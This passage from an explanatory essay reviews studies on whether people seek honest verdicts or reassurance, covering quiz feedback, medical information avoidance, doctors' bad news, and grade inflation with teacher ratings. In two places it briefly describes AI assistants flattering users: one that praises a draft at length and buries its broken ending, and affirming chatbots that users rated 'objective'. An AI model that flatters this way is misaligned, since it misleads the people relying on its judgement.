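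Several differences in design could explain why the experiments disagree. Rao and Eil's participants revised ten probabilities at once, after a comparison whose strength they had to work out themselves. The students who heard from Wise Bob and Joke Bob revised a single number after a report of stated accuracy, which gave them less room to interpret it as they liked. Researchers also compare news about the self with news about different things, such as a robot, a random number, another person's score or the weather, and each of these can be easier or harder to think about than one's own intelligence. When experimenters kept the event the same but made it seem more relevant to people's self-image, people gave good news more weight.

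A writer who hears that her story is not ready may therefore discount the verdict somewhat more than she would discount praise, but these experiments do not make that certain. They give stronger evidence that a single honest verdict, good or bad, often changes people's minds less than it should.

### How many refuse, and how many would pay

A student can ask for a verdict and then underreact to it, so her interest in hearing it has to be measured separately. After the four reports, Mobius and colleagues offered to tell the students for certain how they had done. Each student bid for $2 alone, for $2 plus a private email with her result, and for $2 plus the email and a web page that all participants could see. The result was either "coarse" (top half or bottom half) or "precise" (her exact position). The researchers set the price at random, so students had no reason to bid more or less than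 an offer was worth to them. The difference between two bids shows how much a student valued the information or the publicity.

| What the bids measure | Average value | Share with a negative value |
|---|---|---|
| Learning privately which half she was in | 16.5 cents | 9% |
| Learning her exact position privately | 40.0 cents | 9% |
| Having others see which half she was in | −52.3 cents | 66% |
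| Having others see her exact position | −71.1 cents | 71% |

About 9% of students would give up money to avoid a private verdict on their ability. The other 91% valued the verdict at zero or more, but this includes students who would accept it for free and not pay for it. On average, students valued the full truth more than a rough version, but neither was worth much to them, which suggests only mild interest.

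They disliked publicity far more. Two-thirds or more would pay to keep others from seeing the result, including many who wanted to know it themselves. Someone who avoids asking a teacher or colleague for an opinion may therefore want to keep the verdict private rather than avoid hearing it. She can ask an AI assistant without a human audience, so people might seek honest verdicts from it that they would not seek from one another.

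Even the 9% should be read with care, because students' bids were often sloppy. Most bid less than $2 for a payment of $2. A student who meant to bid the same amount twice, but entered $1.90 for the money and $1.80 for the money plus her result, would appear to dislike information. Mobius and colleagues point out that students with a negative value for the coarse result usually had one for the precise result as well (a correlation of 0.77). This is not conclusive, because both values are calculated by subtracting the same bid for $2, so an error in that bid would affect both. Their formal test also rejected the idea that the negative values were only mistakes, assuming that errors in different bids were independent and normally distributed.

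The students who refused provide more convincing evidence. Less confident students were more likely to place a negative value on the result, and the researchers could test whether low confidence was a cause. They had randomly assigned students to nine versions of the quiz, some much harder than others. Students who struggled with a hard version tended to blame themselves, even though they would be compared only with others who took the same version. Chance also gave some students more encouraging reports than others of the same ability. Both the quiz version and the reports changed students' confidence, and students left less confident by these chance differences were more likely to refuse, although this finding is statistically weaker than the overall correlation.

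A student who is 75% confident is an estimated four to six percentage points less likely to refuse than one who is 25% confident. The effect is modest, but still considerable given that only 9% refuse overall. It agrees with what Rao and Eil found after bad news and what Golman and colleagues found about expected good news. The people most likely to refuse an honest verdict are thus those who already suspect it will be bad.

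The model with a square-root belief utility predicted this, but Mobius and colleagues get the same prediction without that curve. In their model, each extra point of confidence is equally pleasant. In Köszegi's framework, a person who felt that way would not object to a test. But the person in Mobius and colleagues' model has built up her confidence by reading news in a biased way, and a conclusive result would destroy it. If her confidence is low, she would lose more in comfort than she could gain from better decisions.

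She would act on this, however, only if she knew something about her own bias. Mobius and colleagues also consider a naive person, who takes her inflated beliefs at face value and so sees nothing to protect. She would value the truth just as an unbiased person does and would never pay to avoid it. If the model is right, refusals could be rare because most people are naive in this sense, or because most care little about their score on a four-minute quiz.

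Men and women put about the same average value on their results, but 11% of women and 7% of men would pay to avoid the coarse result. Women were five percentage points less confident than men with the same score on the same version, and they changed their beliefs less after news of either kind. The value women put on the information varied a good deal, and the most confident women valued it more than equally confident men did.

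### Choosing a source that is easier to ignore

People usually choose whom to ask for information, rather than choosing between the complete truth and nothing. Their choice of source can reveal a reluctance to hear the truth that wouldn't show if they were simply offered the information. In *Protecting the Ego*, Castagnetti and Schmacker (2021) had participants choose how to get feedback on whether they ranked in the top half of their group. The ranking was based on an IQ test for some participants and on a randomly drawn number for others. Both groups earned money for accurate beliefs, so they had a financial reason to pick the most informative source.

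People who were learning about their IQ picked it less often. Many chose feedback in which bad news stood out less.

Salience matters even when two sources give the same information. Suppose each source is right 75% of the time. One writes either "top half" or "bottom half". The other writes "top half" in the same cases and otherwise sends a blank page. A person who knows this rule and is 50% confident that she is in the top half should drop to 25% after seeing either "bottom half" or the blank page. If she wants to keep her confidence, she may still prefer the blank page, because she can more easily tell herself that it means nothing.

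An earlier draft of *Protecting the Ego* distinguishes this motive from a preference for sources that are less informative overall. A vague source makes a person less likely to have to lower her opinion of herself, while a muted one gives her the bad news in a form that is easier to misinterpret. Standard theory can explain a preference for the vague source if belief utility has the right shape, but it cannot explain a preference for the muted one, because someone who follows Bayes's rule cares only about what a message implies, not how it looks.

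These choices make it harder to count the people who avoid feedback. A researcher who offered only a yes-or-no choice would have recorded a participant who prefers a muted source as wanting a verdict. The 9% who refused outright in Mobius and colleagues' experiment may therefore understate how many people would avoid a blunt answer if they could choose a gentler source. The control group makes the comparison persuasive, because people choosing feedback about a random number faced the same menu and payments, so confusion about the task should have affected them equally.

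For the writer with a finished story, an assistant is like a muted source if it gives the correct verdict but lets her overlook it, by praising the dialogue at length and mentioning the broken ending in half a sentence.

### What remains a month later

All the belief changes in Mobius and colleagues' main experiment took place within one sitting. Students carried their earlier beliefs forward almost completely from one report to the next, so they showed no sign of forgetting, but the researchers note that this does not rule out forgetting over longer periods.

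The economist Florian Zimmermann tested a longer period in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (2020). His participants took an intelligence test and learned how they compared with a few other members of their group. He asked some of them about their rank soon afterwards and others a month later. Good and bad news both changed beliefs at first, but after a month only the effect of the bad news had faded. Participants also recalled bad feedback less accurately than good feedback, the kind of selective memory that Bénabou and Tirole had assumed in their theory.

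Stronger financial incentives for accuracy reduced the bias. People therefore don't always permanently forget bad feedback, and they may make better use of it when a mistake would have serious consequences. A writer might accept at first that her ending is weak, feel confident about the same draft a month later, and remember the criticism only when she has to decide whether to use her one submission of the year.

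## Do patients want the truth or reassurance?

A medical verdict can determine whether someone has surgery, has children or retires early, while a score on a four-minute quiz changes little in a student's life. Higher stakes make a correct verdict more useful but also more frightening. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, agreed to have his genome sequenced on condition that the results leave out one gene, because he did not want to know what it implied about his risk of Alzheimer's disease, which has no cure.

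### How many people avoid medical information

In *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance*, Offer, Oglanova and colleagues (2025) start from Watson's case and ask how common his choice is. They pooled 92 studies and six survey datasets, covering 564,497 people in 25 countries, and found that about 30% avoided medical information or were likely to.

| Condition | Estimated share who avoid information | 95% confidence interval |
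|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.3% | 12.8% to 35.7% |
| Cancer | 29.1% | 23.3% to 34.8% |
| HIV | 31.7% | 24.6% to 38.9% |
| Huntington's disease | 40.4% | 26.0% to 54.8% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 41.3% | 1.8% to 80.7% |

The order fits the prediction that people refuse information most often when they can do least about it. Diabetes is manageable, while Huntington's and Alzheimer's are incurable. But the intervals overlap, so the order could be partly due to chance. The Alzheimer's estimate comes from three studies with a total of 251 participants, and its interval runs from almost nobody to four people in five.

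"Avoidance" also covers several kinds of behavior in these studies. Some people said they would probably rather not know. Others stayed away from doctors, refused a test, or took an HIV test and never came back for the result. Someone who doesn't come back may dread the answer or may be unable to take another day off work. Only the person who dreads the answer is actively avoiding information in Golman and colleagues' sense.

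Perceived stigma was the strongest predictor of avoidance, with a correlation of 0.36, although only three studies measured it. People also avoided information more if they felt overloaded by it (0.26), and less if they were confident in managing their own health (−0.28) or trusted the medical system (−0.25). Gender, race and ethnicity had no reliable association with avoidance. Even a correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the differences in avoidance between people.

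Several of these predictors have little to do with wanting a favorable verdict. A man who fears that his neighbors will learn he has HIV may be willing to know it himself, like the students who would pay to keep their quiz results from others. A woman who distrusts her clinic may doubt that its verdict would be correct. Anxiety had a correlation of only 0.14, though it should matter most if dread drives avoidance. In individual studies the correlation ranged from −0.25 to 0.67, perhaps because some people go to the doctor when they are worried and others stay away.

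### The test that most people at risk never take

Huntington's disease gradually destroys a person's control of movement and thought. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and death follows about 20 years later. No treatment slows it. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of having inherited the gene that causes it, and since 1993 a blood test costing a few hundred dollars has been able to show with certainty whether they did.

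*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2011) uses records of 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who knew they were at risk for Huntington disease and had not taken the genetic test when they joined a long-running study. Fewer than 10% took it over about ten years.

Roughly every nine months, participants estimated their own chance of carrying the gene, and a clinician examined them and recorded how strongly their movements suggested the disease. Untested people whose signs left the clinician at least 99% confident that they had the disease put their own chance of carrying the gene at 52% on average, and 11% of them said they had no chance.

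Their average estimate of 52% is close to the risk they were born with, as if they had not taken years of developing symptoms into account. Some may not have known their risk was higher, because the clinicians did not share their assessments with participants and early signs are easy to miss in oneself. But people also failed to act on their symptoms. Those who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to have retired as people of the same age and gender who knew they did not. People who were uncertain retired at the same rate as those who knew they did not carry it, even when their symptoms implied at least a 90% chance of having the disease.

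A test result could therefore have changed these people's plans even though it could not have led to a cure. Oster and colleagues argue that people stay untested so they can keep believing they are healthy, which is the trade-off in Brunnermeier and Parker's model of optimism. They estimate that making the test free and effortless would raise the testing rate only from 5% to 10%.

More than 90% of the people in Oster and colleagues' study went without the test, yet Offer and colleagues estimate that 40% of people avoid testing for Huntington's disease. One reason for the gap is that Offer and colleagues' pooled estimates include people who only said what they would do, and someone who says she would take a test may never take it. Oster and colleagues counted only tests that people took, so their untested group includes people who meant to take the test later, perhaps before having children.

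Oster and colleagues also enrolled only people who had not yet been tested, which left out the people most eager to be tested. They doubt that this matters much, because around 5% of their sample got tested, a rate similar to that in other data on people at risk. If they are right, the difference comes mainly from comparing intentions with completed tests.

### Paying not to know

A person might skip a medical test because they dislike needles, are busy or worry about the bill. Ganguly and Tasoff (2016) removed most of these reasons in *Fantasy and Dread*. They offered young adults a test for two forms of the herpes virus, type 1, which mostly causes cold sores, and type 2, which mostly affects the genitals. According to Connecticut Public (2014), the researchers showed participants graphic pictures of type 2 to make sure they feared it more.

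Claremont Graduate University's *CGU study finds that college students will pay to avoid STD testing* (2014) reports that all 194 participants had given blood before they chose whether to be tested. Refusing a test therefore spared them no pain, and it cost them $10. In these early figures, nearly 7% still refused the test for type 1 and nearly 12% refused the test for type 2. The published article reports a larger difference, with participants three times as likely to avoid the type 2 test as the type 1 test.

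If participants had cared only about making good decisions, they should have wanted the type 2 result at least as much, because it would help them protect their partners from the worse infection. They refused it more often, which suggests they dreaded it. The same people were eager for exciting news that they could not use. Each had a 10% chance of winning $100, and the result was in a sealed envelope that they would open about half an hour later. Nearly 43% paid 50 cents to open it at once. When the prize was $10, only about 17% paid.

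Even so, about 88% accepted the test they feared more. The $10 presumably persuaded some of them, as did the way the choice was set up. Participants had to give something up to stay ignorant, whereas people at risk of Huntington's disease stay ignorant unless they ask for a test. Someone who is torn about knowing may go along with whichever option requires less of her.

### Patients who want their results at once

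Surveys suggest that patients want to see their test results. Since April 2021, a US federal rule has required hospitals to give patients electronic access to nearly all test results as soon as they are available, often before a doctor has read them. Steitz, Turer and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results*, surveyed patients and caregivers at four academic medical centers about this practice. They found that 95.7% of respondents wanted to keep getting results immediately through the hospital's online patient portal.

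Bad news hardly changed their answer. Among the 2,453 people counted as having results that were not normal, 95.3% wanted immediate release in future. Only 1,741 of them had described their result as "not normal"; the rest had chosen "other" or did not know. People in this group were more likely than those with normal results to say that seeing the result had made them more worried (16.5% against 5.0%), but many apparently thought the extra worry was worth it.

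The survey overstates how many people want every result at once. Only 18.8% of those who received it replied, and people who liked the system may have been more willing to answer. The researchers also invited only people who had already opened results online, which excluded anyone who had seen a notification but could not bring themselves to click on it.

The question also did not offer patients the option of never knowing. They had already taken their tests, and in most cases a doctor would have given them the result a few days later, so they were choosing between hearing the news now and waiting for it. A person can dread a diagnosis and still find waiting worse, particularly if she fears that the delay means something is wrong.

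Richwine, Steitz and Everson (2026), in *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*, analyzed a nationally representative American survey, using answers from 6,045 adults who had received test results in the previous year. In 2024, about 58% of them saw results online before hearing from their doctor or nurse. Only 28% recalled having a choice about whether to receive results that early. Opening results that have already arrived is weaker evidence of wanting them than asking for them in advance. Only two-thirds of the early viewers said they understood what they saw well or very well.

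Frequent checking can also be a sign of confusion. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* (Lustria, Atrinawati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 39 studies, found that patients who already have their results often log in and send messages to find out whether a borderline value matters or whether their doctor has seen it.

Better evidence comes from a Dutch teaching hospital that let patients set the delay before their test results appeared online. *Patients' choices regarding online access to laboratory, radiology and pathology test results* (Hulter, Langendoen and colleagues, 2023) reports the settings of 4,592 patients. For blood and urine tests, 76.9% chose the shortest delay, one day, and 19.9% chose seven days. For scans and tissue samples, the shortest delay was seven days, and 94.8% chose it. Fewer than 1% chose "never" for either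 kind of result. The portal warned patients that they might see a result before talking to anyone about it.

Patients made these choices in advance and for real results, so the choices count for more than answers to a survey. However, they concern when and where patients read a result. Someone who chose "never" would not see the result on the portal but could hear it from her doctor, and some patients already got their scan results in person on the day of the scan. The researchers interviewed seven people who had changed their settings, and three of them had lengthened the delay to avoid disappointment or the anxiety of reading something they could not understand. The review *Communicating blood test results in primary care* (2025) found that patients generally preferred short waits, but that some, including people with cancer, would have preferred a delay because they became anxious while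 waiting to discuss the results.

### The right not to know

Medical ethics protects the small number of patients who want no result at all. The Council of Europe's 1997 Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine entitles people to know any information collected about their health, but requires respect for their wish not to know it. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Lisbon recognizes a similar right for patients who explicitly ask not to be told, unless someone else's life needs protection.

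The argument for a right not to know is weakest when not knowing can harm other people. A person who declines a Huntington's test mostly affects her own plans, although her children may also want to know their risk, while a person who declines an HIV test may infect someone else. In Oster and colleagues' model, forcing someone to take a Huntington's test would leave that person worse off, but the benefit to others can justify encouraging HIV tests.

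A doctor who asks "Do you want to know?" only when the result is bad reveals the result by asking. To respect a patient's wishes, the doctor has to ask before the test, or at least ask every patient in the same way. The Dutch portal does this by having patients choose a setting in advance.

The right not to know applies only when the patient has chosen not to be told. It does not let a doctor withhold a prognosis on a guess that the patient would rather not hear it, and it does not entitle anyone to a false verdict. A patient who asks not to hear her prognosis can change her mind later, but if she is falsely told that she is doing well, she loses that choice because she doesn't know she is missing anything.

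### How patients rate a doctor who gives bad news

Doctors have long feared that patients will blame them for bad news. *Patient Perception of Physician Compassion* (Tanco, Rhondali and colleagues, 2015) tested this fear with 100 advanced cancer patients at a Houston clinic. Each watched two roughly four-minute videos of a doctor talking to a patient, both played by actors. The fictional patient had already had several rounds of chemotherapy and was too weak to benefit from more.

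In one video, the doctor explained clearly that no treatment options remained. In the other, he spoke vaguely about possible future treatments if the patient regained some strength. The doctor made five empathetic statements in each video and kept the same posture. To check that only the content differed, three of the researchers watched the videos without sound and compared the voices without pictures. Two similar-looking actors each played the doctor in both versions, and the researchers varied which actor gave which message and which video came first.

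| | More optimistic doctor | Less optimistic doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Median compassion score (0 is best, 50 is worst) | 15 | 23 |
| Patients who rated him trustworthy | 63 | 39 |
| Patients who rated him able | 73 | 50 |
| Patients who preferred him | 57 | 22 |

The remaining 21 patients had no preference. Because the doctors were equally kind, the difference in ratings must have come mainly from what they told the patient. The favorable message also made the vaguer doctor seem more trustworthy and more capable, though both judgments ought to depend on accuracy. Cheng and colleagues' participants similarly called affirming chatbots "objective".

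Before watching the videos, the patients also said how they liked to receive medical information. On average, they showed no significant preference between optimistic and realistic messages, and their answers did not predict how compassionate they later found the doctors. So even if a patient said she generally wanted realism, the researchers could infer little about how she would react to a realistic doctor.

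The order in which the doctors appeared also affected their ratings, though it had nothing to do with the verdict. The doctor who came second got a median compassion score of 14, against 23 for the first (lower is better). Going second helped a doctor about as much as being optimistic did. The researchers balanced the order, so it cannot explain the preference for the optimistic doctor, but a clinic that compared two doctors without doing so could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

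The patients were watching videos of someone else's consultation. They had nothing to decide, and the researchers told them the videos did not reflect their own condition. With their own treatment at stake, they might have valued clarity more or resented bad news more. They had also lived with advanced cancer for some time and had probably heard bad news before, so newly diagnosed patients could react differently.

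A study of real appointments found a smaller effect in the same direction. Tranberg, Ekedahl and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of “bad news” and “neutral/good news” on patients' perception*, asked 186 Swedish cancer patients to rate their doctor's empathy after a consultation. The median was 44 out of 50 among those who had just received bad news and 48 among the rest. Real patients can't be randomly assigned to bad news, so the groups differed in other ways; prostate cancer, for example, was common in one and rare in the other. The doctors may also have concentrated on the facts and listened less when giving bad news, although they spent longer on those consultations (a median of 45 minutes, against 30).

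Immediate ratings might matter less if patients corrected them later. In *The effect of message content and clinical outcome on patients' perceptions* (Tanco, Azhar and colleagues, 2017), 128 people with advanced cancer rated a doctor in a video, read that the fictional patient had done badly, and rated the doctor again. They became less willing to choose the optimistic doctor for themselves or their families, but found him as compassionate as before.

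Patients did not give the less optimistic doctor credit for being right. Their overall impression of him fell by an average of 1.17 points, versus 0.79 for the optimistic doctor, and both doctors' ratings for professionalism also fell. Apparently patients held the bad outcome against whichever doctor was associated with it. Patients who rate a doctor in hindsight can therefore penalize honest warnings as well as false hope, unless they are asked specifically whether the doctor's forecast was accurate.

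### Mistaken hopes of cure

Cancer patients who rate their doctor's communication highly are also more likely to be mistaken about their treatment. *Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer*, by Weeks, Catalano and colleagues (2012), reports on 1,193 Americans who had chosen chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had already spread at diagnosis. In such cases, chemotherapy can extend life and ease symptoms, but it does not cure the disease. When interviewers asked patients how likely it was to cure them, 69% of those with lung cancer and 81% of those with colorectal cancer gave an answer other than "not at all likely", the only one counted as accurate.

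Patients also rated how well their doctors listened, explained things and gave them the information they wanted. Among lung cancer patients who gave a perfect score, 74% had inaccurate expectations, compared with 61% of those who gave less than 80 out of 100. For colorectal cancer the figures were 85% and 72%. After adjusting for other differences, Weeks and colleagues found that the odds of inaccurate expectations were 1.9 times as high among patients who gave a perfect score as among those who gave less than 80.

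This could mean that patients reward doctors who encourage false hope, but the researchers had no record of what the doctors said. Hopeful people may rate everything more generously, including their doctor. Others may understand that they will die of the disease and prefer not to tell an interviewer. The researchers also counted "a little likely" and "don't know" as mistaken, which makes the total larger, although the link with communication ratings was similar when they counted only "very likely" as wrong.

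Mistaken hopes remained common in later studies. In *Clinicians' and Advanced Cancer Patients' Estimates of Treatment Efficacy and Toxicity* (2023), a Spanish study at several hospitals, 74% of patients misjudged whether treatment could cure them. *Expectations concerning cancer treatment* (2024) compared the expectations of patients with advanced lung cancer to those of their oncologists. About 78% of the patients and 21% of the oncologists put the chance of a cure above 50%. Some patients may therefore have gotten their hopes from a doctor who held them too.

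For *Anticancer Treatment Goals and Prognostic Misperceptions among Advanced Cancer Outpatients* (2022), researchers interviewed 90 patients whose disease had progressed or whose health had worsened, just after an appointment. Almost 88% wanted their oncologist to tell them their prognosis, but only 35% said they had heard it that day. About 62% wanted the doctor to look for ways to keep their hope up. Although 73% thought they had a better than even chance of being cured, this doesn't mean they had asked for false comfort.

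A doctor can tell a patient the truth and still be reassuring. She can say that the cancer is incurable and also talk about controlling pain or living to see a grandchild's wedding. But talking vaguely about future treatments is easier and, if the Houston patients are typical, gets better ratings.

### Satisfaction scores and antibiotics

Most colds and sore throats are viral, and antibiotics do not work on viruses. The correct verdict is often that the patient will recover without a prescription, which can disappoint someone who took a morning off to see a doctor. Critics worry that scoring doctors on patient satisfaction, as some employers and websites do, encourages unnecessary antibiotics.

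Higher patient ratings for doctors who prescribe more antibiotics would not be enough to show that patients prefer reassurance to the truth, because some of those patients need the antibiotics and are grateful for good care. A doctor who sees only a low rating also cannot tell whether the patient was unhappy with the verdict or with the explanation.

### Why some patients seek a result and others avoid it

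The most obvious difference between the results people seek and those they avoid is whether the disease is treatable, but treatability is hard to separate from how frightening the disease is. Huntington's and Alzheimer's, for example, are both incurable and among the diseases people fear most. In the herpes experiment, more people avoided the result for the more frightening type, although neither type is curable. Ganguly and Tasoff also ran an experiment with a fictional disease, in which some participants timed their tests much as standard theory predicts, while others delayed longer when the disease was more severe. A treatment probably makes people more willing to get their results both because they can act on a bad one and because it is less terrible to hear.

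The effect of prior risk varies. Students who expected a low quiz score were more likely to refuse to learn it, but people with a higher risk of Huntington's disease were more likely to get tested. New symptoms often prompted them to do so. Depending on the data, half or more of the people who develop the disease eventually get tested to confirm what they have already inferred from their symptoms.

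The square-root model, in which a person's belief utility is k√p when her chance of being healthy is p, can account for part of this. Learning the truth lowers her average belief utility by 0.25k if that chance is 25%, but by only 0.09k if it is 1%. She has most to lose when she suspects bad news but still has hope. Once she is nearly sure she is ill, she has little hope left to lose, and a diagnosis may help her to retire or arrange care. This explains why people seek confirmation late in the disease, but not why testing also increases at lower levels of risk. Oster and colleagues find that a model in which untested people can choose to be optimistic fits their data better than models based on a dislike of information.

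Whether patients want the truth depends as much on what they are deciding as on the disease. A person considering a Huntington's test can keep her hopes by not taking it. A patient whose blood is already at the laboratory can keep hers for only a few more days, and she usually wants the result. A patient who rates her doctor already has the news, so her rating can't show whether she wanted it. One patient might choose the one-day setting on a portal, read that her cancer has returned, and give the doctor who explains it a lower score for empathy. A hospital would conclude that she wants the truth if it looked only at her portal setting, but might conclude that she wants reassurance if it looked only at her score.

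## Do students want accurate grades or generous ones?

A student's grade goes on a transcript that employers and graduate schools read, whereas a medical result usually stays between a patient and her doctor. Suppose the writer takes a college fiction course. She can consistently want her teacher to explain exactly why her ending fails, so that she can revise the story, and to give her an A, which would help her get a job.

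*The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) reports that students pointed to online job applications that blocked anyone with a grade average below 3.5 from continuing. An applicant with a 3.45 could know exactly how good she was and still need one generous grade to get past the cutoff. Similarly, most of the students who took Mobius and colleagues' logic quiz would have paid to keep their result from others, but few would have paid to avoid learning it themselves.

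Generous grades help weaker students most. Suppose half the students in a course are strong, and a lenient teacher gives an A to all of them and to half of the weak ones. An employer who knows this will treat an A as a two-thirds chance that the student is strong. This helps a weak student who gets an A, because a strict teacher's grade would have shown that she was weak. It hurts a strong student, whose A would otherwise have proved her ability. If the employer can't tell lenient courses from strict ones, the weak student gains even more. She can benefit without believing the grade herself, since praise from an evaluator she knows to be a flatterer can still persuade someone who has never heard of that evaluator.

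### Cornell publishes its median grades

In 1996, Cornell University's faculty senate voted to publish the median grade in every course online and on transcripts. It reasoned that a B− where the median is C+ often reflects better work than a B+ where the median is A. If readers of a transcript could see the difference, students might be more willing to take strictly graded courses. But more than ten years later, Cornell had carried out only half of the plan, according to *Grade Information and Grade Inflation* (Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman, 2009). Students could look up the medians online, but employers reading a transcript still saw only the grade.

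Students used Cornell's published median grades to find lenient courses. *Quest for Knowledge and Pursuit of Grades* (Bar and Zussman, 2005), an earlier working paper from the same project, analyzed more than 800,000 course records from 1990 to 2004. It tracked the same courses over time to test whether more students enrolled after a year with a high median. Before Cornell published the medians, enrollment was unrelated to them. Afterwards, a median one full grade higher, such as an A instead of a B, was associated with about 18% more students. The website averaged 103 visits a day when students were signing up for the next semester's courses, compared with 48 outside registration periods.

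The 18% applies to courses above the introductory level that ran once a year and had at least ten students. When the researchers added courses offered every semester and very small courses, the effect was small and no longer statistically significant. They had expected this, because many courses offered every semester are compulsory and Cornell did not publish medians for the smallest ones. They also concede that a high median could reflect good teaching rather than lenient grading.

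Stronger students were less drawn to courses with high median grades. In a typical course, about 35% of students had scored at least 1,450 on the SAT, the college admissions test. That share fell by 4.5 percentage points for each full grade added to the median. This fits the example above, in which strong students have the least to gain from a lenient teacher.

This switching had only a modest effect on Cornell's grades. In a rough simulation, Bar and Zussman found that it could have raised the average grade by 0.02 points. The actual average rose by about 0.08 points between 2000 and 2004, and better-qualified students accounted for about 0.03 of that.

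These students knowingly chose lenient courses before they were graded. They had little reason to think they would learn much about their ability from an A that half the class also got, so they probably wanted it for their transcripts. Some may have just wanted less work. In *Study Finds Median Grade Reports Lead to Inflation* (The Cornell Daily Sun, 2007), one student said she had compared workload and median grade before choosing a course.

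### Wellesley caps its average grades

Wellesley tried to make its grading stricter rather than publish more information about grades. From fall 2004, the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students was not supposed to exceed 3.33, or a B+. Economics and most science departments already graded below that level, so only the more generous departments had to change. This let Butcher and colleagues compare the two groups of departments before and after the cap, using records of more than 8,000 students from 1998 to 2008.

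| Outcome in the generous departments | Change relative to the other departments |
|---|---|
| Average grade | −0.17 points, about a sixth of a letter grade |
| Chance of a straight A | −14 percentage points, from about 29% |
| Enrollment in courses under the cap | About −19% |
| Number of students majoring in the department | About −30% |

Enrollment in advanced courses, which the cap did not cover, did not change in the same way. This makes it less likely that the generous departments were losing popularity for some unrelated reason. But comparing the two groups of departments exaggerates how many students the generous ones lost, because a student who switched from sociology to economics counts as both a loss for one group and a gain for the other.

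Economics gained majors, the other social sciences lost them, and the humanities' share stayed about the same. Some critics of grade inflation hope stricter grades will move students to the natural sciences, but the students who left did not mainly go there. Some may have been protecting their averages. Others may have changed majors because the stricter grades were more accurate, so that a student who had gotten an A− in everything could now see where she was weaker.

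The earlier generous grading had hidden real differences between students. In the generous departments, the cap lowered grades by about 0.30 points among students with the lowest verbal SAT scores and by 0.36 among Black students, roughly twice the average drop. Butcher and colleagues point out that Wellesley directs tutoring to subjects where it sees large gaps in grades, so lenient grading may have kept help from students who needed it. But they also say the added pressure over grades may have made some students perform worse, in which case the cap would have partly caused the wider gaps.

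### What students reward when they rate teachers

Teachers who give higher grades tend to get higher ratings from students. Students may be rewarding generosity, or good teachers may help them learn more, which would raise both their grades and their opinion of the teacher. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need one case where only the grading changes and another where only the teaching does.

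Wellesley's cap comes close to the first case, because the college forced grades down in some departments without asking anyone to teach differently. Ratings of teachers in those departments fell by 0.11 on a four-point scale, from an average of about 3.4. The share of students who strongly recommended their teacher fell by five percentage points, and the share who did not recommend their teacher rose from about 5% to just over 7%. Nearly all students submitted ratings, because they had to if they wanted to see their grades promptly. Teaching quality could explain the drop in ratings only if teaching happened to get worse in those departments at the same time. But some students may have been annoyed by the policy itself rather than by their own grades.

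The US Air Force Academy is close to the second case. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) uses records of 10,534 students whom the academy assigned to teachers at random, so strong students could not seek out the best teachers or the most generous ones. Everyone in introductory calculus followed the same syllabus and took the same exams. One teacher graded the first question for every student, another graded the second, and so on. Teachers set no quizzes or assignments of their own, so a lenient teacher could not raise a student's grade.

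Every student then had to take more advanced courses that relied on calculus, including several in engineering, so Carrell and West could measure how each calculus teacher affected students' scores in calculus and in later courses. When they ranked the teachers on each measure, those whose students did well in calculus tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.36), and those whose students did well in later courses tended to get lower ones (−0.31). The teacher who did the least for students' later performance had the sixth-best ratings.

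Good teaching, in the narrow sense of preparing students for the coming exam, therefore raises both grades and ratings, and lenient marking cannot explain the link in this course. But students did not give higher ratings to teaching that helped them later. All of the calculus teachers saw the exam in advance, and Carrell and West suspect that the less experienced ones, whose students did better in calculus but worse afterwards, kept more closely to the material on it.

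The pattern is less certain than the story of the sixth-best teacher suggests. A teacher who was one standard deviation better raised scores by only about 5% of a standard deviation. The negative relationship between a teacher's effects on current and later scores was not statistically significant in the main model. When Carrell and West looked at all subjects in an earlier version of the study, ratings were merely poor predictors of later performance.

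*Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2011) found a similar pattern among students who entered Bocconi University in Milan in 1998. The university had randomly assigned them to a class in each compulsory course. Teachers who did more for students' later grades got worse ratings. A teacher one standard deviation more effective by this measure scored about half a standard deviation lower for overall teaching quality, enough to drop from the middle of the ranking to the 31st percentile. Teachers whose students got higher grades in the current course got better ratings.

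Bocconi's teachers marked their own students' exams, so higher grades in the current course could partly reflect leniency, although a coordinator checked for large discrepancies. But students rated their teachers before the exam, so they could reward a teacher only for the grade they expected, not the one they got.

In both studies, a poor teacher might seem effective later on because students who had done badly worked harder to catch up. Carrell and West mention this possibility but could not rule it out. Braga and colleagues accounted for students' earlier grades and got similar estimates of each teacher's effectiveness, which makes this explanation less likely at Bocconi.

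### Why a student might mark down a teacher who helps her

Braga and colleagues explain their result with a model in which students care about grades, dislike effort, and rate a teacher by how well off they feel. One kind of teacher coaches students for the exam, so everyone gets the same grade with little work. The other teaches the subject in depth, and students' grades depend on how hard they work.

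Suppose coaching gets everyone 40 points for no effort. With the demanding teacher, an average student chooses to work enough to score 70, but the work feels to her like a loss of 35 points. That leaves her with 35, which is less than 40, so she prefers the coach even though her grade would be much better with the demanding teacher. A stronger student scores 100 with the demanding teacher, and the work feels to her like a loss of 50. That leaves her with 50, so she prefers the demanding teacher. In this example, the average student rates the demanding teacher lower because of the work, not because she dislikes accurate grades.

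The model predicts that abler students' ratings will be a better guide to good teaching. This held at Bocconi, where ratings matched teachers' effectiveness more closely in classes with more high-scoring students. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, although the questionnaire covered the whole course. Immediate ratings apparently depend partly on how students feel when they fill them in.

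### Do students value comments on their mistakes?

Comments on an assignment rarely go on a transcript, so students can welcome criticism there with little to lose. Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, studied such comments in an advanced machine learning course at Princeton with 88 students and 11 teaching assistants. The teaching assistants graded each answer first. For a randomly chosen share of the answers, software then showed them an AI-drafted comment, which they could edit, send or ignore. The drafts therefore could not affect the grades.

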